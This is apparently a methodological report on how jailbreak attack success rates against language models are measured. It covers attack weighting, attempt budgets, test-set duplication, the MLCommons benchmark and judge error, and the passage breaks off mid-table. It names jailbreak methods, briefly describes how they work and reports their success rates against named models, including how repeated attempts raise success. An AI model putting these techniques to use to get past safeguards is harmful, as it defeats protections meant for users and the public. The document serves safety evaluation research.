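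The cause is a single attack, random variation, which succeeds on 92% of goals against gpt-oss-20b and 54.5% against GPT-4o. It is the only family in which GPT-4o does better. Its weight is 9% when all attacks count equally, 33% when the three families count equally, and 6% when it shares the automated half of the weight with seven other attacks. If the other ten attacks are weighted equally, GPT-4o has the lower average success rate once random variation has more than about 19% of the total weight. Adding two variants of random variation with the same success rates would also put GPT-4o lower, at 63.4% against 65.5% for gpt-oss-20b, even with every attack counted equally.

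Weighting by family stops the seven model-driven attacks from dominating the average, but it also gives one attack a third of the weight only because He and colleagues had no others of that kind.

The reversal recurs when the evaluation is repeated on the HarmBench goals with a different attacking model. gpt-oss-20b has the lower mean when attacks count equally (63.1% against 66.6%) and the higher mean when families count equally (70.7% against 63.8%). The reversal does not occur on 100 goals from another test set, JailbreakBench. There, weighting by family reduces the lead of gpt-oss-20b from 17.6 points to 5.8 with one attacking model and from 9.0 to 1.3 with the other, but its mean is still lower.

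Some comparisons in the original results don't depend on weights. All eleven attacks succeed less often against gpt-oss-120b than against gpt-oss-20b or either Llama model, so no weighted average could rank it behind them. Nine of the eleven also succeed less often against it than against GPT-4o, and the random variation attack would need about 65% of the total weight to put GPT-4o first. Checking whether one model does better on every attack is quick and worth doing before arguing about weights.

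Llama-3.1-70B has the second most robust average of the five models against the template attacks, but the least robust against the model-driven attacks. A developer who tested only with templates would overestimate its robustness. Its template ranking also depends on one attack, DeepInception, which wraps requests in nested fiction and succeeded on 3.5% of goals. The other two template attacks succeeded on 93.5% and 96.0%. Without DeepInception, Llama-3.1-70B would be the least robust of the five against templates as well.

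The ranking also depends on how attacks are grouped into families. If GPTFuzzer counts as a template attack, as Xu and colleagues class it, Llama-3.1-70B drops from second place to fourth against that family.

The weights do not affect the strongest-attack ASR. The plain means range from 38.5% to 81.7%, but the strongest attack against every model is ReNeLLM, which succeeds on 97.0% to 99.5% of goals. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and nests it in another task. The differences in the means therefore reflect how the models handle the other ten attacks.

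### Sharing weight among similar attacks

Redundant tests are also a problem in other kinds of AI evaluation. To address this, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposed weighting tasks by a method called Nash averaging. It treats the results as a game in which one player picks a model to get a high score and the other picks a task to get a low one. Each task's weight is the probability that the second player picks it at equilibrium, when neither player can gain by changing strategy. Copies of a task share the probability that one task would have had, so adding them doesn't change the weighted average.

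This method gives all the weight to ReNeLLM when it is applied to He and colleagues' results with attacks as the tasks. ReNeLLM is the most successful attack against gpt-oss-120b, which is also the model that resists ReNeLLM best, so neither player has a reason to switch. The weighted average then matches the strongest-attack column. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* concedes that the method takes control away from the user.

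*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) rejects the aim of making scores ignore copies of a task. If copies make no difference, evaluators lose one way to give important tasks more weight, and the final score may depend on a handful of tasks even when there is plenty of data. The objection applies to jailbreaks when the number of variants is informative. For example, a template with thirty versions in circulation may be widely used, so an evaluator estimating everyday misuse might be right to give it more weight.

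A less drastic approach is to let similar items share some of their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weights based on the distance between items. Every item should keep some weight, near-identical items should have nearly equal weights, and adding a copy should change only the weights of items close to it.

The other requirements conflict with giving a cluster of near-copies exactly the weight that a single item would have in its place. Suppose attack A is unlike B, C and D, which are all similar. A and the cluster each get 1/2. If B, C and D are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. But if C and D are almost identical, they count as one item next to B, so B gets 1/4 and C and D get 1/8 each. If the whole cluster then shrinks until its members are barely distinguishable, B still has twice the weight of C, although near-identical items should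 have nearly equal weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement that a cluster's total stay fixed.

Their method also leaves the evaluator to choose how to measure the distance between attacks, and for jailbreaks that choice is most of the problem. Attacks with similar wording can succeed on different goals, and attacks that work in different ways can succeed on the same goals, so distances based on wording would give different weights from distances based on results.

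### The MLCommons benchmark

Evaluators can also deal with the problem earlier, when they choose the attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. They selected attacks using a taxonomy of mechanisms, the ways attacks get past a model's safeguards. The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms, and each attack is classified only under its dominant mechanism.

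One study implemented twelve attacks, with at least one in each category, but scored only eleven. It excluded the only attack in the content framing and deception category because of a limitation in its automated judge, so that category has no weight in the results.

The test covers eight open-weight models and 264 goals, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Each model received every goal in plain words and again in the versions the attacks produced. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The benchmark's Resilience Gap is the difference, 7.57 percentage points.

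Because the models, underlying goals and judging procedure were the same in both conditions, the pooled figure is reasonable evidence that well-known attacks made this group of models less safe on average, but it describes the individual models poorly. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must average about −0.5 for the overall average to be 7.57.

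The pooled gap depends heavily on how many models of each size were tested. MLCommons aimed for five of each, but two of the ten models it selected became unavailable. Giving the two size classes equal weight would raise the average gap from 7.57 points to about 10.

The figures for attack categories and kinds of harm vary as much:

| Part of the results | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
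| All results | 11.08% | 18.65% |
| Role-play and template attacks | | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of perturbation | | 12.0–14.9% |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Role-play attacks get unsafe responses at almost twice the pooled rate. Each kind of harm has the same weight in the pooled rate, so a rise in help with weapons counts the same as an equal rise in defamation. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses about violent crimes more than tenfold, but the pooled rate less than doubled.

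Maple, Yucel and colleagues offer several explanations for why some models looked safer under attack, but they cannot tell from their data which are correct. A model may have recognized the jailbreak and refused it. It may have answered harmlessly only because it failed to understand a disguised request, and a more capable successor might understand the request and comply. The judge may also have failed to decode a harmful response. They add that a model trained to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak would improve its score even if it also rejected harmless prompts, which is a reason to read such scores alongside a measure of capability.

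They also warn against reading the pooled figure as progress since an earlier version of the benchmark. The gap was 19.8 points in that version, but it used different models, goals, attacks and judges. They do not treat the absolute rates as precise, because the judge made too many errors.

Two choices made the attacks stronger than an average configuration would have been. For each attack, the team tried a range of published settings on three models and kept those with the highest success rates. One attack also used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and that model was one of the eight under test. The team noticed this only afterward and calculated how much it could matter. Each attack supplies about one-eleventh of a model's responses, so if R is the model's unsafe rate under attack, removing one attack can lower R by at most (1 − R)/10. If R is 30%, the largest possible drop is 7 percentage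 points, which would require the attack to have succeeded every time.

Outsiders cannot reweight a model's results because MLCommons does not publish them by attack category or kind of harm. It also keeps secret which attacks it uses, so that developers can't train against them. It plans to release the more detailed results once it can attach margins of error.

### Fixed templates and live testers

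"Human jailbreak" can mean a prompt that a person wrote in advance or a live attack, in which a person reads the model's refusal and tries something else. The 21 templates and encodings used by He and colleagues are of the first kind, and nobody changes them when a model refuses. MLCommons likewise allows no human intervention while the models are answering.

Fixed prompts also reflect the period in which they were collected. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of filters that try to detect jailbreaks, uses 666 prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources, dating from December 2022 to May 2023. Even a filter that blocks all of them has only been tested on prompts from those six months. Luo and Han found that old persona templates did worse than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that such prompts can quickly become less effective.

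Success rates for the two kinds of human attack also estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish universal attacks, which apply the same transformation to every goal, from goal-specific attacks, which can use a new prompt for each. Fixed templates are universal, but live testers can tailor every prompt. They also separate attacks tuned on the test goals from attacks tuned on other goals. A tester who keeps trying prompts for a test goal until one works is tuning on the test goals, but a template from an old forum post usually was not tuned on them.

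Averaging old templates together with live testing can hide most of the live testers' success. Suppose ten old templates each succeed on 2% of goals and a team of live testers succeeds on 60%. If the testers count as one attack among eleven, the mean is 7.3%. Averaging the templates first and then giving templates and testers equal weight yields 31%. Neither average describes either kind of attacker, so it is better to report 2% and 60% separately.

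### Requests that count twice

Test sets contain near-copies too, most clearly AdvBench, a widely used set of about 520 harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of its requests were near-identical to others in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, against nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. HarmBench has less duplication, but 16% of its requests were near-copies at the looser threshold, against 3.5% in the GSM8K sample it was compared with.

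The way AdvBench was written probably explains this. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, AdvBench's creators wrote 50 of the requests by hand and then generated ten new ones from each.

Duplicate requests affect a success rate in the same way as near-copies of an attack. If 20 of 100 requests are versions of the same one, a model that answers those 20 and refuses everything else has an ASR of 20%. Counting the 20 as a single request lowers the ASR to 1 in 81, or 1.2%. Duplicates can also hide a weakness if the model reliably refuses the repeated request. Nguyen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using a subset of 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

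Many test sets contain equal numbers of requests for each kind of harm, which gives every kind the same weight in the total. The success rates for different kinds still can't be compared because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. A model may face an easy test on adult content and a very hard one on hate speech, so a higher success rate for one kind may only mean that its requests were milder. The comparison would be sound if the requests for each kind were a sample of what users actually ask, because the rates would then show how often the deployed system misbehaves in each.

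### Requests that should not count

Some requests deserve no weight because they are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found such requests among ten political ones, which came from a set covering 16 categories. Even without a jailbreak, the original study reported success rates of 31% for Llama 2 and 52% for Vicuna, and for some models the rates in categories such as adult content were between 80% and 94%. The "harmful" requests in the adult content category include one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

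The political requests have a subtler fault. Most of them ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, without giving the details it would need. Some leave out the word "political", so the model may reasonably assume they mean a marketing campaign. In the published examples, Meta's Llama 3 often gave generic advice or asked for more information, and it refused the only request that would clearly have broken the policy. A model that refused that request and answered the other nine would have an ASR of 90% in this category, although its ASR on the one clear violation would be 0%.

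Invalid requests can also reverse a ranking. If q is the share of requests that are harmless, a is the success rate on the harmful ones and b is the rate at which the model answers the harmless ones, then

ASR = (1 − q)a + qb

provided that the judge counts every answer as a success. Let a fifth of the requests be harmless. One model answers 10% of the harmful requests and all of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 28%. Another answers 20% of the harmful requests but only half of the harmless ones, and its ASR is 26%. The second model looks slightly safer, although it helps with twice as many harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones.

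MLCommons screened its requests partly by how models responded to them. It started with about 12,000 candidates and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two of twelve models. It ranked these by how many models responded safely, and two reviewers chose 24 for each kind of harm from the top 75. The reviewers preferred short, direct requests with a clearly harmful aim. MLCommons also left out requests for specialized advice, such as medical or legal questions, because its rules allow a model to answer them if it adds a disclaimer.

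This screening should remove most harmless requests, since models rarely refuse those. It also favors requests that most models handle safely when they are worded plainly, so the 11.08% baseline is partly a result of the selection and not an estimate of how often models give unsafe answers to harmful requests in general.

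## How many attempts each attack gets

An attack's success rate depends on how many tries it gets at each goal, and papers often give different attacks different numbers of tries. Weighting attacks in an average, however, assumes that each one has a single success rate.

### From one attempt to many

ASR@K is the fraction of goals on which an attack succeeds at least once within K attempts. Let sᵢₜ be 1 if attempt t on goal i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then, with t running from 1 to K,

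ASR@K = (1/n) Σᵢ [ maxₜ sᵢₜ ]

This rate can never fall as K grows. To see how fast it can rise, suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and

Pr(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 392. The chance rises only because the attacker collects more responses, each still 1% likely to be harmful.

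In many attacks, the attempts are not independent. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating a fixed template gains nothing. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal uses the results of earlier attempts, so p changes between attempts. Several responses to one reworded prompt are also related, because a poor rewording makes each of them less likely to succeed.

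### Two systems that change places

Even when attempts are independent, the probability p that an attempt succeeds usually differs between goals. Suppose each attempt against system A has a 5% chance of success on every goal, while attempts against system B always succeed on 10% of goals and never on the rest.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% |
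| 3 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 10% |

An attack is twice as likely to succeed against B as against A with one attempt, but less likely with three and far less likely with fifty. A is the safer system if most people who misuse a service try once and give up, but B is safer if they can write a script that repeats the request.

The one-attempt rate therefore cannot predict the fifty-attempt rate. Putting B's average of 10% into the formula gives 99.5% at fifty attempts, but the true figure is still 10%. For a given average chance of success, ASR@K is highest when every goal has the same chance, so the formula overstates it whenever some goals are harder than others.

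In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used PAIR to attack two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The version with extra safety training was easier to jailbreak at small attack budgets but harder at larger ones. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 75% of goals with the extra training and 98% without it.

### A shared limit on calls to the target

To compare attacks fairly, He et al., whose results supplied the model rankings in the previous section, let each attack call the target model up to 100 times per goal and stop it at its first success. Every response counts as a call, including refusals, blocked answers and anything an attack generates while warming up. If an attack requests several responses at once, each counts separately. The protocol produces a curve showing the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 calls.

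The ranking of two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B changes with the number of calls allowed. Within five calls, TAP, in which a second language model searches a tree of possible prompts, succeeds on 60.5% of HarmBench goals, and Best-of-N, the random-variation attack, succeeds on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reaches 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

The lead at five calls is 34 of the 200 goals, but the lead at 100 calls is only nine. He and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. The reversal also appears on the 100 JailbreakBench goals, where they averaged the results over five models. The table shows five of the eight attacks they ranked there. The last row, calculated for this report, is the plain mean of all eight attacks.

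| Attack | 1 call | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |
| **Mean of eight** | 10.4% | 32.0% | 39.8% | 53.0% | 58.9% | 65.7% |

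PAIR ranks last of the eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM is the strongest at every budget. Whether TAP or Best-of-N ranks higher depends on the model as well as the budget. Against GPT-4o, TAP still leads after 100 calls on the HarmBench goals, with a success rate of 85.0% compared with 54.5% for Best-of-N.

A final success rate also doesn't show how quickly an attack succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM succeeded on 99.0% of HarmBench goals and Best-of-N on 96.0%, but ReNeLLM used an average of 2.5 calls per goal and Best-of-N used 27.4.

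### Calls, computation and helper models

He and colleagues chose calls to the target as their main budget because every attack on a closed model has to make them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. But some attacks make fewer of these calls by relying heavily on the attacker model, which writes their prompts. The next table shows what four attacks needed to succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B.

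| Attack | Calls to the target | Average calls to the attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |

These attacks rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Best-of-N needs no attacker model, while ReNeLLM needs many attacker calls because it checks each rewritten prompt before sending it and often rewrites it again.

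Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure attacks by the computation they use, counted in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They borrow the idea from traditional security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (pieces of text) takes about 2NL operations. They add up the operations used by the target, the attacker model, the judge and any gradient calculations, then report how many an attack needs to succeed on half the goals.

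Comparing attacks by compute instead of steps can also change their ranking. Against Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded on 97% of HarmBench goals within ten steps, a set of templates on 94%, and gradient search on 73%. To reach 50% success, the templates needed 23 trillion operations per goal, PAIR needed 39 trillion, and gradient search needed 400 trillion. Gradient search uses more compute because each step tries 128 candidate changes on the model before producing a single response.

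However, computation is a doubtful measure of a model's own resistance. Ehghaghi et al. found that gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase would therefore remain even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both models. He et al. add that outsiders cannot know how much computation a closed model uses.

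Neither budget includes the work that went into an attack beforehand, such as writing a list of jailbreaks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), an earlier proposal to count computation, notes that an attack using a ready-made list would register as using no computation. He and colleagues concede that counting calls to the target model also leaves out this earlier work.

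### Comparisons with unequal attempts

Giving attacks different numbers of attempts can determine the result of a published comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues, who proposed an attack that varies the model's decoding settings, such as temperature, without changing the request. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for gradient search.

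Their attack collected 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Gradient search refined its prompt for 500 steps but got only one response. The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1. If each response had a 1% chance of achieving a goal, that goal would almost certainly count as a success for their attack and a failure for gradient search. To match the attempts better, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 prompts that gradient search produced along the way and counting a goal as a success if any of them works.

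The two numbers don't show whether gradient search is the better attack. Its 500 steps used a great deal of computation, which may have been more than the other attack used.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the decoding settings mattered. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The success rate with one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to a small chance, which is often enough for one of 49 attempts to succeed. The settings therefore helped mainly because the attack had so many attempts.

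Nguyen and colleagues varied the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna, using 50 goals from AdvBench. In the main test, DeepInception got one response per goal. The other attack, which repeatedly rephrases a request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses per goal. In the second test, each attack could produce at most five responses per goal.

| Attack on Vicuna | Original budgets | At most five responses each |
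|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rephrasing | 64% | 16% |

Rephrasing went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit after Nguyen and colleagues cut it from five searches to one. The cut removed four of its starting points along with most of its responses. Each round builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer starting points from the effect of fewer responses. They also did not repeat the runs to see how much the rates vary.

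The rise for DeepInception is easier to interpret, because only the number of responses changed. If each attempt had a 32% chance of success on every goal, five independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 85% of goals. The observed rate was 66%, as one would expect if some goals were much harder than others, although with 50 goals and a single run, chance could explain part of the shortfall.

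### Asking again without a jailbreak

If an attack gets fifty attempts, the natural baseline is to send the plain request fifty times. Many papers send it once.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain requests on Llama 2 7B, using 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. That comparison had reported a 31% success rate for plain requests with one response each, but had given the jailbreaks about 50 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

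The match is inexact because the two studies used different judges and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature. Some of the requests are also harmless, as the previous section described. Still, a 60% success rate with 50 tries is little evidence that a jailbreak's rewording does anything useful.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default, asking Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times. With one response per request, their Qwen3 judge had classified none as successful. With 100, it classified at least one response as successful for half the requests, though an informal manual check gave a figure of about 42%. Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes, which also have more chances to occur with more attempts.

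Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones can be much more resistant to repeated attempts. He et al. tested Best-of-N, which changes the prompt slightly on each attempt, on three newer models. Within 20 calls, it succeeded on 7% of JailbreakBench goals for GPT-5, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they ran the models at temperature 0, so these figures are little evidence of what repeating an identical request would do under ordinary settings.

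### Settings are part of the budget

Someone who can choose an attack's settings can also try several of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, whose tests of PAIR and a coded attack appeared in the previous section, therefore propose that papers at least list every configuration tested with its success rate and report the two measures from that section. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is how far the best rate is above the mean, as a share of the best. Union Coverage is the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeds.

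They argue that different configurations succeed on different goals, in answer to the expected objection that the best configuration is what matters because an attacker will use it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best configuration of the coded attack succeeded on 17% of goals, while the 36 configurations together succeeded on 43%. They also expect the objection that some attacks have too many settings to test, and reply that authors need only report the settings they tried.

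Both measures mix the choice of settings with the number of attempts. The nine PAIR configurations combine three system prompts (standing instructions to the attacker model) with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral-7B, the sensitivity across all nine was 0.425, but six of those had fewer than three rounds. Among the three configurations with three rounds, the best rate was 69%, the mean was 59.0% and the sensitivity was 0.145, so most of the apparent sensitivity to settings came from stopping early.

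Union Coverage has a similar problem. The coded attack got one response per goal in each configuration, so the 36 configurations that together covered every goal on Mistral-7B amounted to 36 attempts at each goal. If the model's answers vary between attempts, running the best configuration 36 times would also have raised its rate, but Maple, Kumar and Tapwal did not run that comparison. Union Coverage still shows what an attacker could achieve by trying every configuration, but not how much of that came from varying the configuration rather than making more attempts.

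### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results from fewer. The obvious method, estimating p for each goal from the attempts already made and putting it into the formula, underestimates the risk. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The predicted risk for that goal would then be zero, although 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

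Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread of p over all the goals at once. They assume that attempts are independent and that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and α determines how many goals have a chance close to zero. If n is the number of attempts already made and N the number of interest, their main estimate is

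ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose an attack has succeeded on 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The attack has failed on the other 40%. Increasing the attempts tenfold to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 16% and gives a predicted ASR@1000 of 84%.

They tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges on 159 HarmBench goals. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their largest error was about six points. Their data contain another reversal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained suffix generator at one attempt, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt and led by 92.6% to 75.2% at 1,000.

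The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share of resistant goals by the same factor. Biroli (2026) tested this in *Escaping Alignment* with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench goals and found that the factor grows with the number of attempts. The measured exponent (the counterpart of α) was about 0.1 at two attempts. At that rate, a tenfold increase in attempts would remove a fifth of the resistant goals. The exponent passed 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and at that rate a tenfold increase would remove 99% of the resistant goals.

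Biroli's alternative assumes that extremely resistant goals are rarer. When it was fitted to at most 100 attempts per goal and extended to 10,000, its estimates of the share of resistant goals were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. Biroli's law also predicted better under a stricter judge, but most of the tests added noise inside the model rather than rewording prompts, so the result may not carry over to every attack.

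The size of the test set also limits what the curve can show at very large budgets. With 400 goals, the smallest nonzero share that can remain unsolved is one goal, or 0.25%. Once only the hardest goal is left, the curve describes only that goal. Biroli argues that this can explain why success suddenly sped up at large budgets in an earlier study.

Some results do not fit a Beta curve even with few attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the method failed when attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals but rarely for many others, and it offers no prediction beyond the 100 attempts measured.

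### Averages that mix budgets

Systems A and B show what can happen when one average includes attacks with different budgets. Suppose an evaluator tests both systems with one attack that gets 50 attempts and m attacks that get one, and that every attack has the same chance of success per attempt as in the earlier example. B's average is always 10%. A's average is

(92.3% + m × 5%) / (m + 1)

With one attack of each kind, A averages 49% and looks much worse than B. With 17 one-attempt attacks, A averages 9.8% and looks slightly better. The number of attacks of each kind decides the ranking, as the family weights did in the previous section. Here, the average also doesn't describe any attacker, because anyone who can make 50 attempts with one attack could make 50 with each of the others.

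He and colleagues ranked eight attacks on JailbreakBench. The attacks' mean success rate is 10.4% if each gets one call and 65.7% if each gets 100. An evaluator who set the number of calls separately for each attack, perhaps by copying it from the paper that introduced the attack, could get almost any mean in between.

Even with the shared limit in that study, some attacks make fewer calls than others. The three template attacks have only five or eight fixed prompts, but their results are reported alongside those of attacks that make up to 100 calls. This is reasonable at temperature 0, because sending the same templates again should produce the same answers. On a service that gives varied answers to the same prompt, repeating the templates could raise their success rates.

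An average can also hide a change in the number of attempts. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, the eight attacks got from one to 25 responses per goal, and their mean success rate on Vicuna was 47.3%. If the results for DeepInception and rephrasing are replaced with those from the five-response test, one rate rises by 34 points and the other falls by 48, but the mean only falls to 45.5%.

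## Who decides that an attack succeeded

Each extra attempt produces another response for the judge to mark as a success or a failure. The success rate includes the judge's mistakes, which can favor one attack or model over another.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and it counts a response as a success if the response contains none of them. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, since a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still give no useful help. The rule can also count a successful attack as a failure, when a response gives full instructions but includes a listed phrase in a warning.

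Trained classifiers learn from labeled examples. HarmBench's classifier takes the goal and the response as input and predicts whether the response carries out the goal. Some researchers reuse classifiers built for content moderation, but those detect harmful language. They may flag an insulting reply that answers nothing and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

Prompted language models follow written grading instructions. Some give a single verdict on the whole response, and others fill in a graded rubric. In StrongReject's rubric, the model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

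score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which counts as a success if the cutoff is 0.5. JADES, a newer judge, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

The MLCommons evaluator scores each response on two scales from 0 to 2, for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and whether it helps someone cause it. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale is a violation. A response that endorses a crime but gives no practical help is therefore a violation under the MLCommons rules but a refusal under StrongReject's instructions.

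Researchers usually check software judges against labels from people, but those people also need a definition of success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), labelers looked for willingness to comply, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organization FAR.AI, required specific and actionable guidance. Vague instructions could therefore count as a success under the first definition but not the second. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues urge caution about any figure for a judge's accuracy when nobody has defined success.

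### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let a be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the definition. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks. Harmful responses add TPR × a to the measured rate and harmless ones add FPR × (1 − a), so on average

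measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally safe systems look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems give harmful responses half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The counts below, for 100 responses per system, follow from their figures.

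| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses marked as successes | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses marked as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| **Measured ASR** | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of system A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of system B's harmless ones, so A's measured attack success rate is 14 points lower than B's even though the two systems are equally safe.

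If the two error rates are the same for both systems, the formula gives a more reassuring result:

difference in measured ASR = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If a judge has the same error rates on everything being compared, the gaps between measured success rates shrink, but the order stays the same as long as the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR). A ranking therefore depends less on how often the judge errs than on whether its error rates differ across the things being compared. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, includes a check of this. A person labeled 250 responses from four experimental conditions and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones would have shifted the four success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points without changing any of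 the main orderings.

Judge errors can distort a claim that a single system is robust, because false positives outnumber true positives when successful attacks are rare enough. Suppose a defense lets through 1% of attacks, and the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones as successes. The measured attack success rate is then 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false positives.

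### False positives add up over attempts

If a goal counts as a success as soon as the judge flags one response, every attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response by mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, then with 100 attempts per goal it would report an expected success rate of 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In practice, errors on similar responses tend to be correlated, so the reported rate may grow more slowly with the number of attempts. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the judge needs to recognize only one harmful response when an attack gets several.

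Judges disagreed in this way in the previous section's test, where Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. The success rate was 50% according to their Qwen3 judge, which follows StrongReject's instructions, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 100% when responses were checked against a list of refusal phrases. The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

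### Three judges on the same attacks

In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same three judges to eight attacks on three models. The table gives each attack's success rate over all three models, with 50 goals per model.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
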